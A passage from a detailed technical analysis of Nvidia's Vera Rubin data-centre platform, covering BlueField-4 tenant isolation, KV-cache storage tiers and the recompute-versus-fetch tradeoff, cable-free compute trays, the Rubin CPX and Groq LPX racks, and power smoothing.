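Nvidia says computing power has increased sixfold, which makes each core about 1.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth is about half that of an ordinary Grace. When data arrives at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, writing it to the DPU's memory and reading it back out uses 200 of the 250 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so large transfers work best when they skip that memory.

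### Controlling a machine that someone else runs

Many AI companies rent bare-metal machines, which have no virtualization software between the tenant and the hardware. The tenant has full control of the operating system. On a conventional server, the tenant also controls the network adapter settings, which help determine what other machines it can reach.

Cloud companies already use DPUs to keep control of the front-end network. BlueField-4 adds the Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture (ASTRA), which extends that control to the eight ConnectX-9 adapters in the tray. Nvidia describes an arrangement that works roughly like this:

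1. The operator sends a rule to BlueField-4 through a management port that the tenant can't use. The rule might let a tray exchange data only with other trays that the same customer rents.
2. Software on BlueField-4 turns the rule into adapter settings and sends them to each ConnectX-9 over a dedicated connection.
3. The adapters enforce the rule in hardware. The GPUs' data does not have to pass through BlueField-4, which has only an eighth of the adapters' combined bandwidth.

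A tenant with full administrator rights can send and receive data but can't see or change the rules. BlueField-4 and the control circuits of the adapters form a trust domain, a part of the machine that only the operator's software can control. Nvidia presents the single point of control as an advantage because an operator can manage both networks with the same tools, but an attacker who took over BlueField-4 would also control both.

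### The cache of a thousand long sessions

BlueField-4's other main job is to help store KV caches, whose size depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 114,688 bytes per token

*Building py-kvcache* (2026), a study of caching on solid-state drives (SSDs), gives the same figure. GLM-5.3, a far larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs less than half as much, probably because it compresses keys and values before storing them. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) puts it at 48.4 kilobytes per token. For a session of 400,000 tokens, such as an agent might build up while working on a large program, that makes

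400,000 × 48.4 KB ≈ 19.4 GB

A thousand such sessions need 19.4 terabytes. The 72 GPUs of an NVL72 have 20.7 terabytes of HBM4 in total, which leaves about 1.3 terabytes for the model's weights and everything else. The 60-layer model from the earlier example, at 123 kilobytes per token, would need 49 terabytes, more than twice what the rack has.

But many of these sessions are paused at any given moment. The operator can delete an idle cache and recompute it later, or move it to cheaper storage.

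### Five places to keep a cache

In January 2026 Nvidia described four existing tiers of storage, G1 to G4, and a new one, G3.5. It gave no access time for the new tier. The last column shows how many of the 400,000-token GLM-5.3 sessions would fit in each tier if it held nothing else.

| Tier | Hardware | Access time | Capacity per NVL72 | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM4 on the GPUs | nanoseconds | 20.7 TB | 1,070 |
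| G2 | Memory of the Vera CPUs | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | up to 54 TB | 2,790 |
| G3 | SSDs in or near the rack | microseconds | depends on the drives | |
| G3.5 | Shared flash on a fast network | not given | about 1,150 TB | 59,500 |
| G4 | Ordinary shared storage | milliseconds | as much as the operator buys | |

The capacity figure for G3.5 comes from a remark by Jensen Huang at CES. According to Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data and keeps public notes on such systems, Huang promised an additional 16 terabytes per GPU, about 56 times the capacity of its HBM4.

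Ordinary shared storage is a poor match for caches because it is designed to protect data that can't be replaced. It keeps several copies, checks that they agree and maintains detailed records. A lost cache can simply be recomputed, so G3.5 can leave out most of these safeguards. Unlike local SSDs, G3.5 is shared, so if an agent's next request goes to a different rack, that rack can still fetch the cache.

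Take one of the GLM-5.3 sessions, in which the agent has just started a test that will run for 20 minutes. Nvidia's software could handle the pause as follows:

1. Dynamo, the program that distributes requests among GPUs, moves the cache from HBM4 to the Vera CPU's memory. At 450 gigabytes per second, a GPU's half of the link, this takes about 43 milliseconds.
2. Other sessions soon need the CPU memory as well. Dynamo and a transfer library called NIXL pass the cache to the tray's BlueField-4, which sends it over the network to a storage server. A second BlueField processor there checks the data for errors and writes it to flash.
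3. The test ends and the agent sends its output to the model. Dynamo finds the stored cache and has it copied back to CPU memory or HBM4 before decode begins, a step that Nvidia calls prestaging.
4. The GPU runs prefill on the new test output alone, adds those tokens to the cache and resumes decode.

The third step takes about 0.2 seconds if the session has the whole BlueField-4 link to itself, and 0.8 seconds if all four GPUs in the tray are fetching caches. The storage servers may be slower still. Each of their BlueField chips has 150 terabytes of flash, according to Huang, which is enough for about nine GPUs. If all nine fetch data at once, each gets about 11 gigabytes per second, and the cache takes 1.8 seconds to arrive. Compared with 1.8 seconds, it hardly matters whether the first byte takes microseconds or a millisecond. Dynamo can hide some of the delay by starting the transfer early,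 but it can't always predict when an agent will return.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026*, this route bypasses the host CPU, which would otherwise add delay. The route at least avoids the CPU's software, but the data may still cross the Vera chip on its way to the GPU, as traffic from the ConnectX-9 adapters does.

### From ICMS to CMX and STX

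Nvidia announced the shared flash tier in January as Inference Context Memory Storage, or ICMS. By March it had renamed the tier CMX, for context memory storage, and introduced STX, a more general design for storage servers and racks. CMX is the first use of STX. The STX rack is one of five kinds of rack in Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. The STX rack has Spectrum-6 switches in the middle, and a bundle of copper cables at the back connects them to the storage servers.

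The hardware changed along with the name. In January, Nvidia planned to use the same Grace-based BlueField-4 in the storage servers as in the compute trays, but its March press release, Nvidia (2026), describes a storage version that combines a Vera CPU with a ConnectX-9. Nvidia now has two rather different products called BlueField-4, and its June datasheet presents the storage processor as an extension of the DPU's platform. Huang's box had four BlueField chips and 600 terabytes of flash, while the STX servers that Lockwood saw in March had two chips and 24 drives. It is therefore unclear whether the promise of 16 terabytes per GPU still holds.

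Accounts of the network also differ. Chu and colleagues describe a third network that carries only caches. Lockwood places the storage servers on the front-end network, close enough to the GPUs that there is no bottleneck between them. According to Nvidia's January article, the caches use the same network as training and inference. A separate network would keep other traffic from delaying cache transfers, but the operator would have to buy more switches and cables.

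Much of the software has to come from storage companies. Nvidia named more than a dozen partners, but Lockwood found that most had made only vague statements and only VAST had explained how its product would work. Lockwood works at VAST, so that judgment deserves some caution, although the notes quote the other companies' statements. VAST runs its storage software on the BlueField-4 in each compute tray, so the GPUs can read from a remote SSD without an extra copy.

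Lockwood expects the largest AI laboratories to write their own software instead. A cache is unusually easy to store. Its contents never change once written, so programs don't need to lock it while they read, and nobody has to back it up. The software would mostly need a table that records which server holds each piece, and detecting failed servers would be the hardest part.

In May Nvidia added security functions under another new name, Vera BlueField-4 STX. These functions inspect an agent's files, network traffic and memory, and can block actions that break the operator's rules. Lockwood again found little integration among the partners. One of them, MinIO, announced support for a function that does not work with the type of storage it sells.

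### Five times what?

Nvidia says that CMX provides up to five times as many tokens per second as "traditional storage", meaning a system that keeps its overflow caches on ordinary shared storage. The figure does not compare CMX with Blackwell or with a rack that keeps the same caches in CPU memory or on local SSDs. An operator whose sessions fit in the 54 terabytes beside the Vera CPUs can expect little benefit from CMX.

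Nvidia's June overview of CMX repeats the fivefold figure without naming the model, the length of the sessions, the number of users or the storage system used for comparison. If CMX only removes wasted time, a fivefold gain requires the GPUs in the baseline to spend 80% of their time waiting for caches or recomputing them. That could happen to a service with very long sessions and slow storage, but a competent operator would probably have made changes before it got that bad.

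The energy claim has the same weakness. In January and June Nvidia claimed that CMX had up to five times the power efficiency of general-purpose storage, while in its March press release it claimed that STX had four times that of "traditional CPU architectures". Nvidia later published storage benchmarks in which the Vera CPU beat an x86 chip at encryption, compression and data recovery, but these tests did not measure tokens per second.

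No outside test of CMX appears to be public as of early December 2026. Independent evidence, mostly from tests with CPU memory, shows that moving caches out of HBM can help. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports on a benchmark that replays long agent sessions, in which all of Nvidia's best results above a concurrency of 20 relied on moving caches out of HBM. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD ATOM*, reloading 32,000 tokens from CPU memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds.

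According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the same benchmark also showed that Nvidia's older H200 GPUs had too little HBM for the model's caches at high load, and that relying on CPU memory led to "unreasonable latency". A lower tier works for paused sessions, but it can't make up for a lack of fast memory when too many sessions are active.

### When recomputing is cheaper

*When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* gives a simple rule for choosing between the two. Recomputing *n* tokens takes *n* ÷ *R* seconds, where *R* is the number of tokens per second that the GPUs process in prefill. Fetching them takes *n* × *s* ÷ *B* seconds, where *s* is the size of the cache per token and *B* the bandwidth from storage. The number of tokens cancels out, so fetching is faster whenever

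*B* > *s* × *R*

For GLM-5.3 on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which processed 52,200 tokens per second, the threshold is

48.4 KB × 52,200 ≈ 2.5 GB/s

The study's remote cache, a single server running the open-source database Valkey, delivered at most 1.7 gigabytes per second. Every fetch from it was slower than recomputing the context. At those rates, the 400,000-token session would take about 11 seconds to fetch and 8 to recompute.

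CMX should easily exceed this threshold, since eight GPUs that each receive 11 gigabytes per second get 88 in total. But the threshold rises with GPU speed. If Rubin ran this prefill 3.5 times as fast, in line with its rated 8-bit speed, storage would have to deliver about 9 gigabytes per second. Faster GPUs therefore make slow storage less useful, which is a reason to upgrade both together.

The rule leaves out several things, including the time needed to look up a cache and schedule its transfer, whatever its size. If these steps take 0.1 seconds, the eight B300s could recompute about 5,000 tokens in that time, so for a shorter prompt, recomputing would be faster than loading from any storage system. *Building py-kvcache* found such a limit at roughly 8,000 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B on the drives it tested. *Characterizing Predictability-Latency Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache*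 (2026) also found that loading could be slower than recomputing for short contexts.

Storing the cache helps more with very long prompts than the rule suggests, because the computation for attention grows faster than the cache does. For Llama 3.2 3B, the bandwidth needed to fetch the cache as fast as recomputing it fell from 23.2 gigabytes per second at 1,000 tokens to 3.5 at 80,000. A slow fetch may also be worthwhile when other prompts are waiting for the GPUs, since fetching uses none of their arithmetic capacity.

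Flash also wears out, and caching writes a lot of data to it. *Gandalf* (2026) tests a method that writes less to flash but accepts some extra recomputing. On recorded coding sessions with Kimi K3, recomputing cost 13 cents per 1,000 requests, against 11 cents for two common methods. SSD wear cost 16 cents, against 49 to 73 cents for the alternatives. Spending 2 cents more on recomputing than those two methods saved at least 33 cents of wear, so being selective about which caches go to flash can save money.

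*MatKV* (2025) is more favorable to flash. It concludes that, for collections of documents that many users ask about, storing all the caches is cheaper than recomputing them. The two findings are compatible because a system writes a document's cache once and may read it thousands of times, while an agent's session keeps growing and may never resume.

Chu and colleagues accept that long sessions need another tier but consider the industry's forecasts of SSD sales for CMX "quite overblown". The GLM-5.3 figures support their doubts. A model with a compact cache can keep thousands of long sessions in CPU memory, and each improvement in compression postpones the need for flash.

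### Racks without BlueField-4

Most hyperscalers had already replaced BlueField-3 in the GB300 racks, and in February 2026 Chu and colleagues expected most to replace BlueField-4 too, with their own modules or a plain ConnectX-9. If they do, the only customers using BlueField-4 in their compute trays will be CoreWeave and a few smaller cloud companies that have less capacity to design their own hardware.

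Replacing BlueField-4 is harder in the new tray but still possible. The tray has no internal cables, so a replacement module has to match the size of Nvidia's and use the same connector. Hyperscalers were redesigning their boards to fit. BlueField-4 is one of only three modules in the tray that Nvidia lets customers change, and the other two handle power delivery and management.

There seems to be no public count of racks that run without BlueField-4. But the forecast fits the list of companies that Nvidia said in March were planning to use STX for context storage. The list includes CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Oracle and the French AI company Mistral, but not Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

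A customer who leaves out BlueField-4, or puts a plain ConnectX-9 in its place, loses ASTRA, a joint feature of the two chips. A hyperscaler's own DPU might do something similar if Nvidia gives it the same access to the ConnectX-9 adapters. Nvidia's form of CMX also needs a BlueField-4 in each tray, although an operator can store caches on flash in other ways. Leaving out BlueField-4 doesn't change how fast the GPUs calculate or exchange data inside the rack.

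BlueField-4 is therefore optional for running a model on an NVL72, and so is Spectrum-6, since other companies' Ethernet switches work with ConnectX-9. A large enough buyer may be able to replace even ConnectX-9, because Chu and colleagues mention a version of the rack for Amazon that uses Amazon's own Nitro network hardware. The NVL72 needs the other three chips, because Rubin GPUs reach one another only through NVLink 6 switches and Vera shares a board with the GPUs it serves.

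## How the chips are assembled into the NVL72 rack

A superchip is a board that holds two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. Two superchips and their network hardware make up a compute tray, a flat drawer that does the job of a server. The NVL72 rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. The switch trays contain the NVLink 6 chips that connect the GPUs.

| Part | Per superchip | Per compute tray | Per switch tray | Per rack |
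|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 2 | 4 | | 72 |
| Vera CPU | 1 | 2 | | 36 |
| ConnectX-9 adapter | | 8 | | 144 |
| BlueField-4 | | 1 | | 18 |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | | | 4 | 36 |

The 18 BlueField-4s are those of Nvidia's reference design.

Nvidia's specification page gives a total of 1,296 chips. It credits each superchip with 30, of which the two Rubin packages account for 24 (a stack of HBM4 counts as one chip), so Vera must have six. Adding the switches, the adapters and two dies for each BlueField-4 gives exactly Nvidia's total:

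36 × 30 + 36 + 144 + 18 × 2 = 1,296

The whole rack has about 1.3 million components and weighs roughly 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 metric tons.

### The rack totals

The next table multiplies the specifications of single chips, as Nvidia listed them in November 2026, by the number of chips in a rack.

| | Per chip | Chips | Rack total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 35 petaflops | 72 | 2,520 petaflops |
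| 4-bit arithmetic, sparse | 50 petaflops | 72 | 3,600 petaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 72 | 1,382 TB/s |
| CPU memory | up to 1.5 TB | 36 | up to 54 TB |
| NVLink, both directions | 3 TB/s | 72 | 216 TB/s |
| Outside networks, both directions | 0.2 TB/s | 162 | 32.4 TB/s |

The last row includes both the 144 adapters and the 18 BlueField-4s. A customer who removes the BlueField-4s without replacing them has 28.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

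The NVLink total is lower than the 260 terabytes per second that Nvidia announced in January and still quoted in July. Each GPU now has 3 terabytes per second instead of 3.6, and Nvidia gives no reason for the change on its specification page. It may be running the links more slowly or using fewer of them. At the new rate, NVLink 6 has 1.7 times the bandwidth of the Blackwell version instead of twice as much, and data moves between GPUs in the rack 7.5 times as fast as it leaves the rack instead of nine times as fast. With 128 tokens per GPU, DeepSeek-V3's expert exchanges would take at least 0.85 milliseconds per decode step, compared with 0.7 at the announced speed.

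Software has to divide a large model across the rack's GPUs so that each GPU works mostly from its own memory. A Rubin GPU reads its own HBM4 at 19.2 terabytes per second but can receive data from other GPUs at only 1.5 terabytes per second, about 13 times more slowly. Nvidia describes the rack as one giant GPU. Boyle exaggerates in *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*, a January post on Nvidia's own blog, by claiming that the rack eliminates the need to partition a model.

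### A compute tray without cables

In the Blackwell racks, the network adapters sat toward the back of the compute tray, close to the GPUs, while the sockets for the outside network were at the front. Signals between the adapters and the sockets ran at 200 gigabits per second per lane. At that speed they would lose too much strength in a circuit board, so they had to travel through thin cables above it.

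According to Chu and colleagues, these cables caused so much trouble because workers had to fit them into a very crowded chassis, where they could easily scratch a cable or damage its end. The cheaper cables for slower PCIe signals were also easy to damage, and they came from several other suppliers, which complicated purchasing. One damaged cable could spoil a tray full of expensive chips.

Vera Rubin moves the adapters to the front of the tray, next to the sockets, so the 200-gigabit signals travel only a short distance. PCIe signals now cover the longer distance, about 500 millimeters, at 64 gigabits per second on each lane. These slower signals lose less strength in a circuit board, so the tray no longer needs cables for them.

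Chu and colleagues describe ten modules of six kinds:

- Two superchip boards fill the back half of the tray. Their rear connectors lead to the NVLink switches.
- The midplane, a circuit board that stands upright across the middle, carries signals between the back and the front.
- Four network modules sit at the front, stacked in pairs on the left and right. Each has two ConnectX-9 adapters, their network sockets and room for a solid-state drive.
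- One BlueField-4 module, one power module and one management module fill the space between them.

The modules slide into place and plug directly into connectors on the midplane. A metal frame guides the modules, and a loading mechanism presses the connectors together.

This design needs better circuit boards. Smoother copper and a less absorbent base material reduce signal loss. Chu and colleagues estimate that the rack uses about 2.3 times as much high-grade board, by area, as the GB300 rack. In February 2026 Nvidia was still deciding whether the longest signal paths needed quartz cloth, which costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is harder to work with. Chu and colleagues think faster assembly and fewer faulty trays save more than the better boards cost.

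"Cable-free" applies mainly to signals inside the compute trays. Chu and colleagues mention power cables inside those trays and a cable in each switch tray that connects the switch board to its management computer. The rack also still has 5,000 NVLink cables at the back, but these come in four ready-made cartridges that suppliers test beforehand, so nobody has to install them one at a time.

### From two hours to five minutes, or one

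Nvidia has given several figures for the time needed to assemble a compute tray:

| Statement | Blackwell | Vera Rubin | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical article, January 2026 | more than 1.5 hours | about 5 minutes | up to 18 times |
| Jensen Huang at CES, January 2026 | 2 hours | 5 minutes | |
| Technical article, March 2026 | nearly two hours | 5 minutes | up to 20 times |
| Blog post, July 2026 | "hours" | 1 minute | |

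The three earlier statements probably describe the same measurement. A Blackwell time of 100 minutes would fit both "more than 1.5 hours" and "nearly two hours", and is 20 times as long as five minutes. The one-minute figure is harder to reconcile with the others, and Nvidia did not explain it. It may come from an automated line. Chu and colleagues knew of only three companies that could automate the work: Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Other manufacturers have to buy trays from them or assemble their own by hand.

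All four statements cover only the time needed to assemble a compute tray, not the time needed to make the modules, put the trays into a rack and test the rack. Some of the saving also comes from moving work elsewhere. Workers used to attach the cold plates, which carry heat into the cooling liquid, during tray assembly, but board factories now do this before the modules reach the assembly line.

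A rack's 18 trays take 30 hours of work at 100 minutes each, or an hour and a half at five minutes each. Reducing the five minutes to one saves only another 72 minutes, a small part of the time between building a rack and putting it into service. Kerravala's report that hyperscalers had halved that time, to about a month, better indicates what customers gained.

Nvidia's claims about repairs vary even more. Its January technical article says the new tray makes servicing up to 18 times as fast, while Boyle wrote the same month that servicing was three times as fast. Both could be true if the larger figure covers only taking a tray apart and the smaller one covers a whole repair.

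### One agent request, step by step

Suppose a developer gives an agent 100,000 tokens of code and asks it to fix a bug. The agent first writes a 500-token patch and runs the tests. It uses a hypothetical model with 60 layers, which stores 123 kilobytes of KV cache per token and uses 40 billion weights for each token. Fifty-eight of the layers have experts with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, and these experts are spread over 64 GPUs. The times assume that every chip and link reaches its rated speed.

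1. The text, about 400 kilobytes, arrives over the front-end network at a BlueField-4, which checks it against the operator's rules. The transfer takes about 4 microseconds. The text then crosses the midplane to a Vera CPU over PCIe.
2. Vera splits the text into tokens, adds the request to a batch and launches the GPU kernels over NVLink-C2C.
3. The 64 Rubin GPUs run prefill. The multiplications by the model's weights take about 4 milliseconds, and attention adds to that. The GPUs write 12.3 gigabytes of keys and values to their HBM4.
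4. In each expert layer, the GPUs exchange token vectors through the 36 NVLink 6 switches. For the whole prompt this traffic adds up to about 1 terabyte, which takes 10 milliseconds. That is longer than the multiplications by the weights, so even NVLink could hold up the Tensor Cores here.
5. One GPU takes over the conversation and collects its KV cache over NVLink in 8 milliseconds. If another rack had done the prefill, the cache would have to come through ConnectX-9 adapters and Ethernet switches, which would take about 60.
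6. During decode, this GPU reads the whole cache from HBM4 for each new token, in 0.64 milliseconds. It also sends the token's vector to the experts over NVLink and collects their results, 58 times per token. At 100 tokens per second, the patch takes 5 seconds.
7. The finished tokens return to Vera over NVLink-C2C. Vera turns them back into text, starts a sandbox and runs the tests for 30 seconds.
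8. Meanwhile, the KV cache moves to Vera's memory over NVLink-C2C in 27 milliseconds. If the tests took much longer, BlueField-4 could send it on to flash storage in another 0.12 seconds.
9. When the tests end, the cache returns to HBM4. The GPUs run prefill on the test output alone, and decode starts again.

The data transfers that happen once per request take less than a tenth of a second in total, so the user would hardly notice if they took twice as long. The exchanges with the experts matter more because the patch requires 29,000 of them, one after another. At the 60 microseconds that Nvidia measured for the smallest exchanges on a GB200 rack, they would take 1.7 of the 5 seconds. Saving 10 microseconds on each would save almost 0.3 seconds.

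### The pod and the SuperPOD

Nvidia also sells other racks that can stand beside the NVL72. They use the same frame, power supply and cooling connections, so an operator can install any of them in the same kind of space. The Vera Rubin POD, Nvidia's design for combining them, has 40 racks of five kinds:

- The NVL72 racks run the models. The pod's 1,152 Rubin GPUs fill 16 of them.
- Vera CPU racks run sandboxes. Nvidia says that one rack can run more than 22,500 at a time, which is about one for each of its cores.
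- STX racks store KV caches on flash.
- SPX racks hold the Ethernet or InfiniBand switches that connect the others.
- Groq 3 LPX racks speed up decode.

Nvidia says the pod has 10 petabytes per second (PB/s) of scale-up bandwidth. The NVL72 racks supply about 4 PB/s of that at the speed announced in January. An LPX rack has 0.64 PB/s, so the pod probably includes nine or ten LPX racks.

The DGX SuperPOD is a different product, a cluster of NVL72 racks that Nvidia sells as a finished system. Its size is uncertain because Nvidia's January technical article describes eight racks, while Boyle describes 14 racks with 1,008 GPUs. Boyle's compute and memory totals match 14 racks, so the 14 is not a typo.

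In both products, NVLink connects chips only within a single rack. Nvidia plans to extend it in the next version of the platform, Rubin Ultra, by using optical links to join eight racks into a group of 576 GPUs. In *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (2026), SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make only a few of these groups, for testing.

### Rubin CPX, the prefill chip

In the request above, the same kind of GPU ran both prefill and decode. Nvidia first planned to move prefill to the Rubin CPX, which it announced in September 2025 and intended to sell from 2026.

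The CPX had one large die instead of two and used GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) lists 20 petaflops of dense 4-bit arithmetic, 128 gigabytes of memory and 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth. At those speeds, the chip had to use each weight for about 2,500 tokens before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, became the limit, compared with about 460 on Rubin. Long prompts easily contain that many tokens. The slower memory cost only a fifth as much as Rubin's, and the chip needed no advanced packaging.

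The CPX also had no NVLink. It would have exchanged data through ConnectX-9 adapters, which Patel and colleagues considered sufficient if each chip handled a different group of layers and passed its results to the next.

Nvidia planned two ways to install the CPX chips. One put eight of them in every compute tray beside the four Rubin GPUs, and would have raised the rack's power from about 190 to 370 kilowatts. The other put them in a separate rack, so that customers could choose the ratio of prefill to decode hardware and add the second rack later.

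Patel and colleagues called the chip a "game changer" and predicted that Nvidia's rivals would have to develop prefill chips too. By February 2026 Chu and colleagues expected Nvidia to keep only the separate rack. They also reported that Nvidia was considering prefill chips with HBM, because the price of ordinary memory had risen sharply and GDDR7 had lost much of its cost advantage. Nvidia presented the LPX rack in March. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* concludes that the CPX rack "evolved into" it, but the CPX was for prefill, whereas LPX is for decode.

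### Groq 3 LPX, the decode rack

The Groq 3 chip is a language processing unit (LPU), a design from the company Groq. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff. Nvidia made the deal in December 2025 and announced the rack less than four months later.

An LPU keeps its data in SRAM, the very fast memory that other processors use for their caches. Each chip has 500 megabytes of it, with 150 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and an LPX rack contains 256 chips:

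| | LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20,700 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 38,400 TB/s | 1,382 TB/s |
| Dense 8-bit arithmetic | 307 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |

The LPX rack has 28 times the bandwidth of the NVL72 but less than a hundredth of the memory.

The LPU also lacks most of the circuits that a GPU uses to schedule operations while a program runs. Before the program starts, a compiler plans every calculation and every transfer between chips, down to the clock cycle. A chip can therefore send a result as soon as it is ready, without checking whether a link is free, and the receiving chip uses the result in the cycle it arrives. The compiler works with 320-byte pieces of data, so a chip can send the first part of a result while it calculates the rest.

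Decode on very large models needs more memory than an LPX rack has, so Nvidia proposes to split each layer between the two racks:

1. A Rubin GPU reads the KV cache from HBM4 and does the attention step.
2. It sends the token's vector over Ethernet to an LPX tray, where a converter chip translates it into the LPUs' own protocol.
3. The LPUs that hold the chosen experts multiply the vector by their weights.
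4. The result returns to the GPU, which starts the next layer.

According to The Cryptonomist (2026), Groq founder Jonathan Ross argued at Nvidia's March conference that if either processor worked alone, the LPU would be used poorly in attention and the GPU would be used poorly in the expert layers. StorageReview reports that only attention needs more memory as a conversation grows. The experts' weights stay the same size, so an operator can calculate in advance how many LPX racks a model needs.

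StorageReview counts 669 billion weights in the parts of DeepSeek-R1 that would move to the LPUs. At one byte each, they take up 669 gigabytes, which requires six LPX racks, or 1,536 chips. Three Rubin GPUs could hold the same weights. Storing the weights in NVFP4 would nearly halve the space, but SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia will add this format only in the next version of the LPU.

The Ethernet link also limits the speed. If each trip to the LPUs or back takes the 5.1 microseconds that Araujo and colleagues measured through one switch, the trips for 58 expert layers take 0.6 milliseconds per token. This alone limits each user to about 1,700 tokens per second, even before counting the time for computation. Operators can divide the users into two groups and have the GPUs handle one group while the LPUs handle the other. This keeps both racks busy but does not shorten the trips.

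Nvidia describes two other ways to combine the racks. LPX can run all of decode if the weights and the KV cache both fit. Or it can run a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens, while Rubin runs the large model and checks all the predictions in one pass. If the draft model predicts four tokens and only the first two match the large model's output, the large model keeps those two and supplies the third. The user then gets three tokens in little more time than one would take, and only the predictions and corrections have to cross the network.

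In August, Nvidia announced that LPX was in full production and published the first outside measurement of its speed. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, on LPX. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 with a context of 10,000, so the longer context did not slow it down. In Nvidia's own test on programming questions, the median was 4,767.

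Nvidia called the result four times as fast as the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's system was private and not yet released, while its competitors' figures came from services open to paying customers. The result also doesn't show how many users the rack can serve at that speed.

The LPUs' main advantage in this test was probably the short delay between chips. Memory bandwidth explains little of the speed. At one byte per weight, reading 31 gigabytes 3,431 times a second requires about 106 terabytes per second, which is less than 1% of the rack's bandwidth and also less than the 154 terabytes per second that eight Rubin GPUs have. But at this speed each token takes only 0.29 milliseconds, and the GPUs would have to combine their partial results in every layer within that time. For Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, 160 such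 exchanges among four GB200 GPUs take about 0.38 milliseconds even with the fast methods of Shen and colleagues.

Gemma 4 31B's weights fit in one LPX rack, and Nvidia's account of the test does not mention any Rubin GPUs. The test therefore does not show how well the two racks share the work of decoding with a large model. Nvidia offers only a projection of that, based on a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights.

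Nvidia says it co-designed the LPX rack with Vera Rubin, but SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia had no part in designing LPX's chip, the LPU. The two racks communicate over Ethernet, and LPX uses Groq's own links internally instead of NVLink. Nvidia's software distributes work across both racks, but their hardware was at most paired, rather than designed together. SemiAnalysis expects the first jointly designed LPU, which would use NVLink, in the generation after Rubin.

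### Can one GPU design serve every phase?

Nvidia has now designed or bought a specialized chip for each of the two phases of inference, effectively admitting that Rubin is a compromise in both. But Rubin can run either phase, so operators can reassign it when demand changes, an advantage that the chips' specifications don't show.

Suppose one operator has 100 Rubin GPUs and another has 60 prefill chips and 40 decode chips, each as fast in its own phase as a Rubin GPU. By day, prefill makes up 60% of the work and the two systems perform equally. At night, longer answers raise the share of decode to 70%. The first operator moves 30 GPUs from prefill to decode and keeps its full capacity. The second has only 40 chips for decode, so it can serve 40 ÷ 70, or 57%, of the same load. To break even during those hours, its chips would have to do 1.75 times as much work per dollar as the Rubin GPUs.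 The mixed-tray version of the CPX rack would have had this risk because it fixed the ratio at two CPX chips for each Rubin GPU.

The CPX also depended on a difference in memory prices that narrowed before the chip reached the market. LPX is less exposed to the memory shortage because it uses no HBM. Samsung makes LPX's chips, so they don't compete with Rubin for production capacity at TSMC, Nvidia's main manufacturer.

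LPX's small memory holds few conversations, which also makes it expensive. SemiAnalysis considers LPUs alone uneconomical for serving many users, and says that GPUs offer higher throughput and lower cost. LPX therefore makes sense mainly for customers who will pay extra for very fast answers. An operator who buys too few LPX racks can still run every phase on the NVL72, but more slowly. Nvidia still describes the NVL72 as the general-purpose part of the platform.

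## Power, cooling, reliability and security

Most AI data centers can draw only a fixed amount of power from the grid, and Nvidia's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* puts power at as much as 40% of a site's operating costs. Power used for cooling or reserved for peaks that don't occur can't be used for computing. Failures also waste capacity, because thousands of GPUs work so closely together on a training job that one broken part can stop them all. To address some of these problems in the chips, Nvidia designed Rubin GPUs to help steady their own power draw and test themselves while they work. The GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange.

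### Flattening the swings

During training, all the GPUs in a job calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together. The swings reach megawatts at a large site. Utility Dive compares the pattern to a steel mill's and notes that it causes problems for grid operators and utilities.

The GB300 NVL72 already had three ways to smooth its draw, which Nvidia described when it introduced them:

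- When a job starts, a cap on GPU power rises gradually.
- While the job runs, capacitors in the rack's power supplies charge when the GPUs draw little and discharge when they draw a lot.
- If the job ends abruptly, the GPUs burn power for a while without doing useful work, so that demand doesn't collapse all at once.

Vera Rubin also combines controlled ramps, power limits and capacitors, but has about six times as much energy storage, or 400 joules per GPU, according to Nvidia. The GPUs monitor how full the capacitors are, which lets the system use them more efficiently.

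An invented example shows why the size of the store matters. Suppose a GPU draws 1,800 watts for half a second while it calculates, then 600 watts for a quarter of a second while it waits. Its average draw is

(1,800 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 1,400 watts

To keep the supply steady at 1,400 watts, the capacitors must add 400 watts for half a second, which takes 200 joules, and recharge during the pause. Rubin's capacitors store 400 joules, which is enough. The GB300's store about 67 joules and could add only 133 watts over the same half second, so the supply would have to provide 1,667 watts. To hold that level through the pause as well, the GPU would have to waste 800 watts. The smaller store would therefore raise both the peak and the average power drawn from the supply by 19%.

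Nvidia has published several figures for the improvement, with different baselines:

| Source | Claimed reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 2026 | Peak current, up to 25% | Not stated |
| Nvidia, July 2026 | Average power, about 10% | Earlier smoothing |
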